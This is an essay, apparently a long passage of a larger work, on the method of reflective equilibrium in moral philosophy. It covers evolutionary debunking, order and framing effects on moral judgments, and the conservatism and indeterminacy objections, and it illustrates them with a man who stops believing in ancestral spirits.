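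The realist may reply that people have reflected on their values for thousands of years and could have corrected the errors that evolution introduced. Street answers that when we reflect on our values, we always assess some evaluative judgments using others, and she cites the wide agreement on reflective equilibrium as recognition of this. If evolution distorted the judgments we started with, it also distorted the ones we use to correct them. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with "contaminated tools".

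The realist's other option is to say that evolution led us towards the truth, because creatures who could recognise what they had reason to do were more likely to survive. If so, an evolutionary account would vindicate our judgments. Street replies that there is a simpler explanation. An ancestor who felt that she should help those who had helped her would tend to receive more help in future. The tendency to feel this way would have spread whether or not there was any independent truth about returning favours, just as the reflex of pulling back from a hot surface protects us without our recognising any truth.

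Street's dilemma threatens realists who use the method, but not constructivists of the kind she describes, who hold that a person has a reason to do something only if she would judge that she has one in reflective equilibrium. On their view, evolution influenced the judgments she started with, but it did not lead her away from independent truths about her reasons, because there are none. A realist has to explain why coherence among evolved judgments should bring her closer to the truth.

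### Which judgments are left to do the correcting?

Singer hoped to keep some moral judgments. He thought that "five deaths are worse than one" and the claim that each person's good matters equally might be rational insights, because natural selection doesn't favour concern for strangers in general. Tersman shows that these judgments are as easy to debunk as the ones Singer rejects.

| Judgment | An explanation that does not assume it is true |
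|---|---|
| Pushing the stranger is worse than turning the trolley | Our ancestors met violence only at close range (Singer) |
| Incest is wrong even without any risk of pregnancy | The aversion evolved to prevent birth defects (Greene) |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers | Parents who felt this left more descendants (Street) |
| Everyone's good matters equally | Christianity spread by offering a mixed empire a morality that ignored ethnic origin (Tersman) |
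| Five deaths are worse than one | Five is a larger number than one (Tersman) |

Singer distrusted our judgments about suicide and euthanasia because they derive from Christianity, so he cannot easily exempt a belief in equality that has the same origin. People reached that belief by reasoning, but that does not make it more secure. Tersman remarks that a clever person who believes in angels can reach reasoned conclusions about how many of them could dance on the point of a needle.

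Tersman's defense of the method works well against limited challenges. If scientists discover a distorting influence besides the fear and anger that Rawls ruled out, the method can accommodate the finding by no longer counting the affected judgments as considered.

But this requires the reasoner to know that an influence is distorting. We can recognise that drink distorts eyesight because we can check what the drunk man saw. Nobody has a similar independent check on whether physical contact distorts our view of killing. Singer judges, without such a check, that closeness doesn't matter. Sackris and Dale similarly object that Greene must already know which features of a case are morally relevant. The debunker therefore relies on a moral judgment of his own, which he has to defend without appealing to the utilitarian conclusion he wants it to support.

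Someone could try to avoid this by excluding every judgment she doesn't know to be reliable. The lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* consider this proposal and initially answer that it would leave no considered judgments worth using. They also compare ethics with physics. Our quick expectations about how objects move are good enough for catching a ball, but a physicist who systematised them would end up with something like Aristotle's physics. If considered judgments derive from similarly quick responses, systematising them might produce an equally limited ethics. Physicists could improve on Aristotle by observing moving objects, so anyone who thinks ethics needs the same treatment has to say what would play the role of those observations.

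Tersman does not think the method can defeat the general challenge. To do so, we would have to find judgments whose best explanation assumes they are true. We can do this for judgments about colour, because we know how light from a red surface affects the eye and the brain. He doubts that anyone can give a similar account of how the wrongness of an act causes us to disapprove of it. Without one, he thinks, no moral theory has real support, whatever method its author used.

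A person using the method can respond differently to these two challenges. If a finding casts more doubt on some of her judgments than on others, it changes which should give way when they conflict. If it casts equal doubt on all of them, their relative weights stay the same, and so does the best way to resolve any conflict between them. Such a finding may make her less sure that her equilibrium describes a truth independent of her, but it gives her no reason to revise one judgment rather than another. An evolutionary explanation is therefore most useful to her when it is specific enough to weaken some judgments more than others.

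### Judgments that depend on the order of the cases

Some experiments bear on particular moral judgments without any speculation about evolution. In a study that Sackris and Dale discuss, Ezio Di Nucci asked people to imagine that a trolley threatens five others and that they can turn it onto another person or themselves. When they then considered the usual switch case, over 60 per cent said they would not turn the trolley, though a clear majority usually say they would.

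In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral scenarios affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect may be permissible where causing it as a means is not. In a 2014 survey, 68.2 per cent of professional philosophers said they would turn the trolley, and in the 2023 follow-up 22 per cent said they would push the stranger, but these figures do not show whether philosophers would give the same answers if the cases came in a different order.

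In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect. They also tested framing, using a version of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the psychologists' original experiment, 72 per cent of participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described in terms of the 400 who would die, only 22 per cent preferred it. Order and framing both had substantial effects on the philosophers in the 2015 study, no smaller than on other academics. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who had to wait and were encouraged to think about other ways of describing the case, or among those who knew the problems or claimed expertise on them. In 2022 Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested five biases and found that expert ethicists were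 slightly less susceptible than laypeople to some of them, but not immune.

These results concern a few well-known puzzles, and they do not suggest that the order of questions would change philosophers' views on slavery. They are still a problem for the method, because a reasoner who compares principles with cases has to consider the cases in some order, and that order may influence which principle she adopts.

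Not every such change is a mistake. Di Nucci's participants may have realised that it is unfair to impose a sacrifice that they would not make themselves, which is the point that moved Thomson. People who see only the switch case may overlook this. The philosophers' changing principles are harder to defend, because they had all read the same scenarios before they were asked about principles. They had only read them in different orders, and the order does not affect whether a principle is true.

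A person who learns of these effects should not rely on thinking harder, since the delay did not help the philosophers. She can write down her verdict on each case before looking at the next, return to the cases in another order some weeks later, and compare her verdicts with those of people who began with a different case. Samuel Director proposes a similar approach, called Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium, which keeps intuitions as evidence but adds a check for bias. If her verdict on the switch case changes with the order, she should give it little weight. Rawls's 1951 conditions would have excluded it anyway, since she can hardly feel certain of it.

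She then has to recheck any principles she based on the unstable verdicts. If she accepted the doctrine of double effect mainly because it distinguished the footbridge case from the switch case, she should now hold it less firmly. But if she also accepted it because it explains a steadier conviction, such as that bombing civilians to spread terror is worse than bombing a factory and foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die, she still has that reason to keep it.

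## Does the method cling too much to what we already believe?

Someone who checks her verdicts for order effects still assumes that the stable ones deserve some weight. Critics question that assumption too. Their conservatism objection is that the method gives existing beliefs too much authority, whether or not they are justified. The objection is especially pressing after a discovery that changes someone's ontology, because she formed her judgments using a view of the world she has since given up.

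### Confidence and credibility

In 1979 Richard Brandt distinguished a belief's *credence*, how strongly a person holds it, from its *credibility*, how much it deserves to be held. Reflective equilibrium starts from credences and makes the beliefs more coherent. Brandt saw no reason to think that this justifies them unless some were already credible. "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" he asks, in a passage that Knight quotes in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. As Knight reads him, Brandt means that a firm moral conviction is no better as evidence than something the person made up, not that moral beliefs are false.

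Coherence can make beliefs more credible only if they already have some credibility. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a suspect was at the harbour last night, and five witnesses independently say that he was. If each is twice as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 78 per cent. If they are only guessing, it stays at 10 per cent, even though their stories agree. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit Nelson Goodman and Israel Scheffler with making this point in the 1950s.

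Beisbart and Brun therefore accept that some judgments must have credibility of their own, and they give Brandt two replies. First, the reasoner needs such judgments only at the end of the process. Before then, she can use theories about intuition, memory or testimony to drop judgments that come from an unreliable source. Second, people usually start from what seems credible to them, and they are reasonably good at telling what is credible. Anyone who denies this is a sceptic about justification in general and has no better method to offer.

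Knight replies that we cannot rule out that moral claims are true partly because people believe them on reflection. That possibility makes a considered judgment slightly more likely to be true than a similar claim that nobody holds. But it adds the same small amount of credibility to every sincere judgment, including cruel ones.

Beisbart and Brun have the better answer, but it concerns people's judgments in general and is less reassuring about a group of judgments that all have the same source. If the five witnesses were repeating what one man told them, they count as one witness, and the probability is only 18 per cent. If he invented the story, the probability returns to 10 per cent.

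### Values that outlive their objects

Peter Singer raised this worry in 1974, long before he used brain scans to argue against common moral judgments. He thought our judgments about particular cases probably come from "discarded religious systems", from warped views of sex, or from customs that helped groups survive in conditions that no longer exist. The British philosopher R. M. Hare objected in 1981 that the forces in equilibrium may be products of prejudice, in which case no amount of reflection can make them a solid basis for morality. Singer's remark about religion raises a further problem, which is that people can keep a judgment after losing the belief that gave it its point.

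Suppose a man's parents taught him that his dead ancestors live on as spirits, who suffer if the family neglects their graves. He judges that he must tend the graves every spring and that selling the field where they lie would be wrong, although a buyer has offered enough to pay for his daughter's education. Then he stops believing in spirits. He no longer thinks neglecting the graves could hurt anyone, but he feels as strongly as ever that he must not sell the field.

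He can make his beliefs fit together again without questioning this feeling. His old principle, that one must not harm one's ancestors, no longer applies to graves. He replaces it with the principle that families must keep the land where their dead lie, which matches all his judgments and doesn't involve spirits. But he adopted the new principle only to fit the old judgments, and he may hold those judgments only because he once believed in spirits.

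A defender of the method can cite Knight's point that a judgment founded on a factual mistake doesn't count as considered. So the man must set aside his old verdicts and judge the cases again. But if he asks himself today whether he may sell the field, he will probably still feel that he may not. This new verdict counts as considered because it doesn't rely on any belief in spirits, yet it may be only a habit he acquired when he had that belief.

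Knight thinks that someone who holds a judgment merely because of outmoded religious views is likely to notice this and give it up, since the method requires him to compare his views with other people's and to ask how his upbringing shaped them. But the man may have other reasons for his judgment too. He loved his grandmother, promised her that he would look after the field, and enjoys meeting his cousins there. To find out how much of his judgment these reasons support, he could think about the grave of a great-uncle whom nobody remembers or visits, and to whom nobody made a promise. If he feels just as strongly about that grave, his conviction probably depends on the spirits.

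### How far may he move?

Whether the man may give up his conviction depends on which version of the method he uses. In 1973 Hare took Rawls to be testing theories against a fixed set of judgments that no theory could overturn. Singer thought Rawls's comparison with grammar had a similar result. Linguists ignore a sentence that a tired speaker has garbled, but otherwise take native speakers as the authority on their language. If we treat moral judgments this way, we can correct only slips, so the man could not give up his conviction, because it is not a slip.

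These criticisms apply to the method as a way of describing someone's moral sense. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes this from using it to decide what to believe about morality, which he considers the method's primary use. *Practical Equilibrium* (Eggleston 2010) also treats the method as a way of deciding what to believe, and this is the use that matters to someone who wants to know what to do after a discovery.

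A later form of the objection applies to that use as well. Brandt in 1985, and later Michael Huemer, argued that even if every judgment is open to revision, the method requires revision only where beliefs fail to cohere. Brandt concluded that it seems to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". The man with the field illustrates this, since his repaired beliefs no longer conflict.

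Rawls also allowed revision where nothing conflicts. Eggleston quotes a passage, found only in the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls calls moral philosophy "Socratic" because once we see the principles behind our judgments, we may want to change the judgments, even if the principles fit them perfectly. When the man says aloud that families must keep the land where their dead lie, he may realise that he doesn't believe it. Beisbart and Brun add that people want their principles to be simple, to cover many cases and to be usable in practice. A rule about burial land unconnected to anything else he values does poorly by these standards, so he has some reason to revise it even though it contradicts nothing.

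Michael DePaul distinguished two versions of the method in 1987. In the conservative version, a person revises her judgments only to remove incoherence, and which beliefs she gives up depends on how firmly she held each one at the start. Once she has listed her beliefs and their strengths, DePaul says, a machine could perhaps make the revisions. He objected that this version treats people as if they already knew as much about morality at the beginning of an inquiry as they ever will. In the radical version, which he preferred, she may change any judgment if reflection leads her to, however firmly she held it. His 1993 book allows for something like a conversion, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and comes to reject much of what she believed.

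DePaul also thought that a person can learn about morality through experience as well as argument. Knight suggests that a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women to make up for what his own upbringing left out. The man with the field might spend time with families who scatter ashes at sea, and see whether they seem to care less about their dead.

The American philosopher Catherine Elgin proposes a position between these versions. She holds that commitments which seem acceptable at the start have "a presumption in their favor". We should not give them up without a reason, but a consideration that had no appeal at first can sometimes displace them. As Knight explains Elgin's thinking in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's beliefs may fit together only because they have ignored whatever doesn't fit, so they need some starting commitments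 to tie the system to something outside it. In a related account, Baumberger and Brun describe an equilibrium as a stable balance between a "conservative" pull from the starting commitments and a "progressive" pull from goals such as simplicity. Computer models of the method assign numerical weights to these two influences.

Eggleston suggests that a theory can be reconciled with an intuition by approving of the person's *having* the intuition, even if the theory fails the usual test of implying it. Act utilitarianism, for example, may imply that an official should punish an innocent person in some unusual case, yet approve of his horror at the idea, because officials who feel that horror do more good overall. Similarly, a theory could permit the man to sell the field yet approve of his reluctance, perhaps because people who care about graves also take better care of their living relatives.

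| Version of the method | What happens to his conviction about the field |
|---|---|
| Narrow | He keeps it and looks for a principle that fits |
| Conservative | He keeps it unless it clashes with something he held more firmly |
| With Elgin's presumption | He gives up whatever depended on the spirits and keeps the rest until he has a reason against it |
| Radical | He considers the question afresh, however firmly he held the conviction |
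| Eggleston's practical equilibrium | He may decide that selling is right but keep the reluctance, if it is good for him to have it |

The charge of conservatism is therefore fair against the narrow and conservative versions of the method. Elgin's version seems the most useful after a change of ontology, provided that the presumption in favor of a judgment lapses when the judgment loses its basis. The judgment's age and strength would not be enough to restore that presumption.

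Beisbart and Brun also argue that a reasoner must not revise so much that she changes the subject, since a theory on which promises have no moral force could hardly count as a theory of promises. This is a problem for the man, because a theory on which nobody owes the dead anything might also seem to change the subject, yet it may be the right theory if the dead no longer exist. He can avoid the problem by asking what he owes to anyone, rather than what he owes to his ancestors.

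He may also be free to change his mind and still not do it. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (Millgram 2014) discusses Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji's view that people seldom leave an entrenched position unless a critic they trust unsettles them from outside. Millgram recommends treating equilibrium as a signal to try out foreign and critical views, not as proof that one's present views are sound. On this advice, the man should be suspicious of how easily a new principle put his beliefs in order, and he might ask his daughter what she thinks about the field.

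### Do people revise a principle when a case goes against it?

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people make at least small revisions of this kind. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) asked 195 people online to judge six short stories and then rate their agreement with several statements on a scale from 0 to 100. One statement was that when lives are at stake, people should always save as many as possible, by "whatever means necessary". Most people strongly agree with this.

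For one group, the last story was the transplant dilemma, in which killing one person for his organs would save five dying patients. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong. The control group instead read a last story with no moral content. About six hours later, 67 of the participants rated the principle again. The transplant group agreed with it less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay.

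The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, with 117 participants who completed both parts. A randomly chosen person from the control group would rate the principle higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 82 per cent of the time immediately and 80 per cent after the delay, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The figure was 67 per cent for participants who rated the principle only after the delay, and so had not been prompted to compare it with the story while it was fresh. In an earlier study, Horne, Powell and Joseph Spino (2013) had found a similar effect using the footbridge case.

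People tend to dismiss or reinterpret outside evidence against their moral views, such as statistics about the death penalty. Horne and colleagues think this method gets around that problem because people find it harder to dismiss a conflict between two of their own beliefs. Their results support this to some extent, but only about a third of the participants returned, and six hours is not long. The researchers also concede that some people may not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing. For those participants, the story may have clarified what the statement meant without changing their minds about it.

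The experiments are also weak evidence against the conservatism objection, because participants lowered their confidence in a principle to fit a verdict that almost everyone shares. A critic who thinks the method protects strong convictions would expect this. To answer the critic, researchers would need to find people giving up a strong verdict because of a principle or a discovery.

### Random killing and idle gods

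Even someone who revises readily may end up with terrible views. In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined a person who judges that killing at random is morally required. He could be calm, well informed and confident, with nothing to gain, and so meet all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. If he then made his other beliefs fit this one, the method would seem to imply that he is justified. Kelly and McGrath suggest the method should admit only judgments the person is already justified in holding. Most defenders reject this restriction because they think reflection is how we find out which judgments are justified.

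Scanlon replies that we can accept that someone has carried out the process carefully without accepting that he is justified. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Knight compares Kelly and McGrath's random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose findings are unreasonable even though he seems to follow scientific procedure. Both replies concede that reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee that a person's views are reasonable. Kelly and McGrath's example therefore counts against every version of the method on which reaching an equilibrium is enough for justification, including the radical one.

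Beisbart and Brun point out that a person with bad starting beliefs may never reach an equilibrium. They also discuss a more realistic case. In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued that some people would accept a rule that licenses the gambler's fallacy. These people's inferences agree with their rule, but both are wrong. Elgin replies that probability theory is a relevant background theory, and anyone justified in accepting it has a reason to reject the rule. This reply works well against the gambler, but no equally established theory is available to refute the random killer.

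Kelly and McGrath's other example concerns whether coherence is enough to justify beliefs. Scanlon had considered the objection that someone could make a set of astrological beliefs perfectly coherent without justifying them. He answered that astrology differs from ethics because astrologers make causal claims that physics and psychology show to be false. So Kelly and McGrath imagined a theologian who describes a system of divine beings that have no observable effects. No science could contradict him, and his beliefs fit together perfectly, but we still wouldn't think them justified. Kelly and McGrath concluded that moral judgments need more than coherence with one another and freedom from outside contradiction to be justified.

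Cordes's reply uses his account of matching. To match a principle with a judgment about a case, a person needs beliefs about the facts of the case, so new facts can upset her moral views, whereas no discovery could upset the theologian's. Cordes admits that being open to revision by new facts is not enough for justification. In his own example, followers of a nature religion link each event, such as a storm, to something the spirits have done, and they revise their beliefs about the spirits when they learn more about the storm. Their beliefs depend on facts and may be perfectly coherent, but they still seem unjustified.

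This example is close to the view that the man with the field used to hold. If he had learned that floods had damaged a grave, he would have concluded that his ancestors were suffering and gone to repair it. He could have responded to such facts all his life without finding out that there were no spirits. To find that out, he needed a reason to doubt that spirits exist, and such reasons come from background theories. Cordes's reply shows that even a narrow equilibrium responds to some facts about the world, but only a wide one gives a person much chance of discovering that the object of a value doesn't exist.

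Folke Tersman thinks we also need empirical support for the reliability of our moral judgments, for example from an account of how they evolved. Cordes thinks such an account might help but doubts that the further support has to be empirical.

### If everything is open to revision

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that the method commits us to nothing. Joseph Raz wrote in 1982 that it merely returns us to "the usual philosophical argument" about the merits of theories. Scanlon largely agrees, but he argues that the method still excludes the idea that we can single out some class of judgments as justified before reflection begins, and the idea that we should leave some class of considered judgments out of the process. Beisbart and Brun compare the method with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists don't have to list the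 reliable processes, and likewise the method need not specify which judgments are credible.

A more practical danger is that someone willing to revise anything may lose convictions she should have kept. Beisbart and Brun note that without some limit on revision, a person could reach equilibrium trivially by choosing any theory and changing all her judgments to fit it. In 1985 David Copp objected that considered judgments are an unstable standard, since they can change while the relevant facts stay the same. He mentioned charisma and pressure to conform as possible causes.

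Knight answers that judgments that change for those reasons aren't truly reflective. He also thinks people should be free to change their minds after hearing new arguments, because no moral view is beyond dispute. But someone under the influence of a charismatic teacher may sincerely believe that the arguments persuaded her. DePaul says reasoners should avoid corrupting experiences, but they would have to rely on their present moral views to decide which experiences are corrupting.

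These charges are most serious for the radical version, and Elgin's presumption weakens them. On her view, the man needs a reason to give up each conviction, and discovering that there are no spirits gives him one only for convictions that depended on spirits. He never fed his daughter for the sake of his ancestors, so he has no new reason to doubt that he should feed her. His belief that he should keep promises to the dying may be harder to decide about. His parents taught him that along with everything else about the spirits, and he may not be able to tell whether he would have believed it if he had never believed in spirits.

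## Does the method settle on one answer?

Two people in this man's position might reflect equally carefully, and one might conclude that promises to the dying still bind him while the other concludes that they don't. Outcomes like this are what the indeterminacy objection is about, and critics make four different claims under that heading:

- Different people can reach different equilibria.
- One person can have several equilibria open to her at the same time.
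- The equilibrium a person reaches can depend on the order in which she deals with conflicts.
- A person may go on revising her beliefs and never reach an equilibrium.

A critic who says the method gives more than one answer may mean only that people with different experiences disagree, which is unsurprising. It would be more worrying if one person's moral views depended on which case she happened to consider first.

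### Different people

Hare and Singer objected in the 1970s that people who start from different judgments will end up with different principles, and Singer concluded that the method is relativist. Rawls had left open whether there is only one equilibrium, and he conceded that the "course of reflection itself" may affect where a person ends up. According to Knight's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls set the matter aside, saying that the search for equilibrium was "a kind of psychology" that did not presuppose objective moral truths.

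Defenders who believe in moral truths can say that the method justifies beliefs but does not guarantee that they are true. Two doctors may each have good grounds for a different diagnosis of the same patient, though at most one of them is right. Knight adds that judging two equilibria to be equally justified is no less objective than judging one of them to be better.

Scanlon suggests that when another careful person reaches a different equilibrium, I should retrace how each of us got there and find where we diverged. We may have started from different considered judgments, one of us may have later changed a judgment that the other kept, or one of us may have considered a principle that the other never thought of. At each point I ask whether I made the better decision or should now revise it. Suppose one of the two heirs believes that promises bind us only because breaking them disappoints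 people, and he has never considered that we might also wrong someone who cannot find out. He then has a reason to reflect further. If neither heir can find a point where one of them decided worse than the other, Scanlon thinks that both views are justified, and he calls this pluralism rather than relativism.

This comparison should bring people's views closer together, but they may still not fully agree. Tersman (1993) argued that once people's beliefs are coherent enough, it is virtually impossible for a claim to be justified for one person and its denial to be justified for another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly difficult to make a simulated community converge on a few equilibria, even though each member was sure to reach one.

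In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich makes a more radical version of the objection, arguing that people may differ in how they reason as well as in what they believe. A group's rules of inference might agree perfectly with the inferences its members accept, even if we find those inferences absurd. The method would then support their rules as much as ours. We could reply that only our rules meet our standards of justification. But we inherited those standards, just as the other group inherited theirs, and Stich asks why we should care about meeting them. He would rather assess ways of reasoning by how well they help people get what they value.

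Stich's earlier example with Nisbett, of gamblers whose fallacious inferences agree with their own rule, was a milder case. In the 1990 book he complains that even the wide version does not rule out ending up with "some quite daffy inferential rule". Beisbart and Brun think this asks too much, since a justified belief can be false, and they note that many people once drawn to the gambler's fallacy have corrected themselves. They also observe that Stich and Nisbett rely on their own intuition when they call it "completely obvious" that such gamblers reason badly.

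Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy usually has other beliefs about chance that a friend can appeal to, but such appeals work less well if the differences go deeper. People use rules of inference to tell whether their beliefs conflict, so two people with very different rules could review each step of their reasoning together and still disagree about what it had achieved. However, Stich's argument depends on how much people's reasoning actually varies, and the mere possibility of such variation is weak evidence that it explains real moral disagreements.

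### One person with several equilibria

The American philosopher D. W. Haslett argued in 1987 that one person can make her judgments and principles fit together in more than one way. Coherence tells her that she must choose one of two conflicting principles, but not which one. Antti Kauppinen and Jaakko Hirvelä (2022), in their handbook chapter *Reflective Equilibrium*, give an example that shows how this can happen. A woman called Oona wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She considers a roughly utilitarian principle, which requires whatever division maximises total well-being, and a roughly Rawlsian one, which requires fair access to advantages and rules that benefit the worst-off. Neither fits all her beliefs, and she would have to revise different ones in each case:

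| Oona's starting belief | If she adopts the utilitarian principle | If she adopts the Rawlsian principle |
|---|---|---|
| Hard work deserves a reward | She gives it up | Hard work *entitles* people to a reward |
| Taxes should provide a good life for everyone | She keeps it | Taxes should pay for education and healthcare |
| We should not interfere with economic choices unless they harm others | She gives it up | We may also interfere to protect equal opportunity |
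| Nobody should be poor when there is enough for all | She keeps it | Unless their own free choices made them poor |
| Determinism is true and nobody is responsible for anything | She keeps it | She sets it aside |

Oona adopts the Rawlsian principle because she trusts her ethical beliefs more than her beliefs about metaphysics. If she trusted her ethical beliefs less, she could just as comfortably adopt the utilitarian principle. Both systems are fairly coherent, so her choice between them depends on how confident she is in those beliefs.

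In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight imagines a more extreme case, in which two complete packages of judgments, principles and background theories contradict each other, each is coherent, and no further consideration bears on the choice. If someone reflects fully and finds that she believes the first package, Knight thinks it is the justified one for her simply because she believes it, although another person in her place might have believed the second. This answers Haslett if the person believes one of the packages, but someone torn between them still has no answer.

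### The order of reflection

Consider a woman who holds three beliefs with different degrees of confidence:

- The owner of a historic house must not knock it down (70 per cent).
- People may do whatever they like with their own property (75 per cent).
- A factory owner must not poison the river that crosses his land (95 per cent).

The principle about property conflicts with her judgments about the house and the river. Whenever she notices a conflict, she gives up the belief she holds less firmly. If she thinks about the house first, she gives up her judgment about the house. When she then thinks about the river, she gives up the principle too, and is left with only her judgment about the river. If she thinks about the river first, she gives up the principle. Nothing then conflicts with her judgment about the house, so she keeps both judgments. The result depends on which case she considers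 first, even though she starts with the same beliefs and follows the same rule.

She can avoid this by reconsidering the judgment about the house once she has rejected the principle that defeated it. That is easy with three beliefs, but someone with ten conflicts to resolve can take them in more than 3.6 million orders. Beisbart and Brun concede that an ideal reasoner could try every order and choose the best result, whereas a real one has to choose where to start. They deny that this is a special weakness of reflective equilibrium, because no theory of justification can tell people with limited time exactly how to proceed. That seems right, but some orders are still better than others. The woman who loses her judgment about the house has made a mistake she could find and correct, so the influence of order is partly a reason to reflect more carefully.

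### Reflection without an end

The American philosopher Daniel Bonevac is associated with a further worry, which the title of his 2004 article, *Reflection without Equilibrium*, describes. Beisbart and Brun cite him for the point that people with limited capacities must choose an order for resolving conflicts without being able to explore where the other orders would lead. One can argue from there to the conclusion that reflection may never end:

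1. A person cannot survey all her beliefs at once, so she resolves conflicts a few at a time.
2. When she changes a belief to resolve one conflict, she may create another, because other beliefs depended on it.
3. Nothing in Rawls's or Daniels's description of the method requires each change to bring her closer to equilibrium overall.
4. So she may return to a set of beliefs that she has already rejected, and if she then reasons as she did before, she will go round the same circle again.

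A familiar puzzle about pain shows how this might happen. Many people believe that a slightly milder pain is worse overall if far more people suffer it. They also believe that if one thing is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. And they believe no number of mild headaches is worse than one person being tortured for years. But we can get from torture to headaches through a long series of slightly milder pains, each affecting far more people, so the three beliefs conflict.

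When someone imagines the torture victim, she gives up the belief that enough slightly milder pains are worse than one stronger pain. When she looks at a single step in the series, that belief seems obvious again, so she gives up the belief that "worse than" is transitive. Then she finds that she ranks some outcomes in a circle, which seems absurd. So she restores transitivity and accepts that enough headaches are worse than torture, until she imagines the victim again and the cycle restarts.

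She could prevent this by scoring each set of beliefs for overall coherence and making only changes that raise the score. She can then never return to a set she has left, so if there are finitely many sets, she must eventually stop. But she may stop at a set that no small change would improve even though a larger change would, so where she stops may still depend on where she began.

Not everyone thinks reflection should end. Wibren van der Burg, in *Dynamic ethics*, argues that writers have put too much emphasis on the product of reflection, as if its purpose were to find eternal or at least very stable truths. This is a good reply if a person keeps revising because she keeps learning new things. It doesn't help the woman with the puzzle about pain, who learns nothing new each time she repeats the cycle.

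### Does the method decide anything?

Some critics think the method fails to settle on one answer because it has hardly any content. Singer thought so because the wide version could accommodate even his own argument against evolved emotions, and a method that accommodates every objection may seem compatible with every conclusion. Raz similarly complained that it cannot guide people in choosing moral views. Tristram McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, goes further and argues that the method is implausible and cannot do what people want a moral methodology to do.

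Beisbart and Brun think Rawls is partly to blame. In his later writings he says the goal is the conception that would survive rational consideration of all feasible conceptions and all reasonable arguments for them. He comes close to telling people to believe whatever seems best, all things considered.

Scanlon largely accepts the charge, but insists that the method still rules out two ways of arguing. He compares it to a "level playing field" on which judgments and principles of every kind compete for our allegiance. So nobody may exempt certain principles from this competition because they are self-evident, or exclude all judgments about particular cases, as Singer proposed in 1974. Knight adds in an encyclopedia entry that several critics of the method have rival methods, which they could hardly have if it ruled nothing out. Brandt, for instance, wanted people to test their desires by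 repeatedly and vividly confronting them with the relevant facts.

Defenders disagree about what else the method rules out. Knight cites Samuel Freeman's claim that it excludes moral scepticism and any doctrine that doubts our capacity for morality altogether. But Beisbart and Brun allow that a person using the method might come to discount all her specific moral convictions, because she is even more convinced that they result from prejudice and upbringing. Their view fits better with the idea that everything is open to revision.

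Scanlon shows that the method has some content, but his exclusions limit how people may argue, not what they may conclude. Two people could respect both exclusions and still disagree about every moral question, so he has a better answer to Singer than to Raz. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight answers Raz by denying that any method could do what Raz wants, because people can choose between moral views only by using their judgments. Appealing to self-evident principles would not help, since people disagree about which principles are self-evident. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think that someone who started only from abstract principles would be more likely to arrive at abhorrent views, because she would have no ordinary moral convictions to hold her back.

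### Which version survives, and at what price?

Beisbart and Brun examine eight families of objections, including the objection that the method doesn't yield a unique result, and think one version of the method can withstand them all. In that version, an ideal equilibrium must be coherent. In reply to the other objections, they also require that the theory serve epistemic goals such as simplicity, that the final commitments not change the subject, and that some of those commitments have credibility of their own.

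Epistemic goals can conflict, so two systems may be equally good. Beisbart and Brun compare this with the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, each of which is better by some standards and worse by others. They argue that nobody would solve that problem by inventing a new theory of justification, and that moral philosophers should not expect to solve theirs that way either.

This version is defensible partly because Beisbart and Brun expect less of it. They say it provides the kind of justification we need for *understanding* a subject through a theory, rather than for knowing which claims are true. Kauppinen and Hirvelä reach a similar conclusion. They suggest that a person could know that it is wrong to bomb civilians even though her principles implied otherwise, but she would not understand why it is wrong or when it might not be. Reflective equilibrium supplies that understanding.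 But the man who has stopped believing in spirits wants both an orderly view of the matter and an answer about whether he may sell the field.

Beisbart and Brun also leave open how much independent credibility an equilibrium needs, and whether justification comes from the final state or from the process of reaching it. The second question matters for the woman with the three beliefs about property. If justification comes from the final state, she does better to end up with both judgments than with one. If following the rules of the process is enough, either result is justified, whatever order she took the cases in.

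### Keeping, reinterpreting or dropping a value

A change of ontology makes several equilibria more likely, because it can remove the objects of a value without telling us what to do with the value. The man with the field can no longer believe that neglected spirits suffer. He can still respond in at least three ways:

| Response | What he now believes | His forgotten great-uncle's grave | What he has to accept |
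|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the value | We can wrong the dead even though they no longer exist | He must tend it | Someone who does not exist can have a claim on him |
| Reinterpret it | Tending graves is a way of caring for living relatives | He may neglect it | His parents misunderstood the duty they taught him |
| Drop it | We owe the dead nothing | He may neglect it | He no longer owes it to his grandmother to keep his promise |

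Each response can be part of an equilibrium if he finds other beliefs to support it. If he keeps the value, he can point out that we think it wrong to slander a dead woman, even when nobody alive will suffer. If he drops it, he can explain his reluctance to sell as a habit from childhood, and base his duty to keep promises on the good that the practice of promising does for the living. The discovery rules out tending graves to spare the spirits pain, but it doesn't rule out the other three systems.

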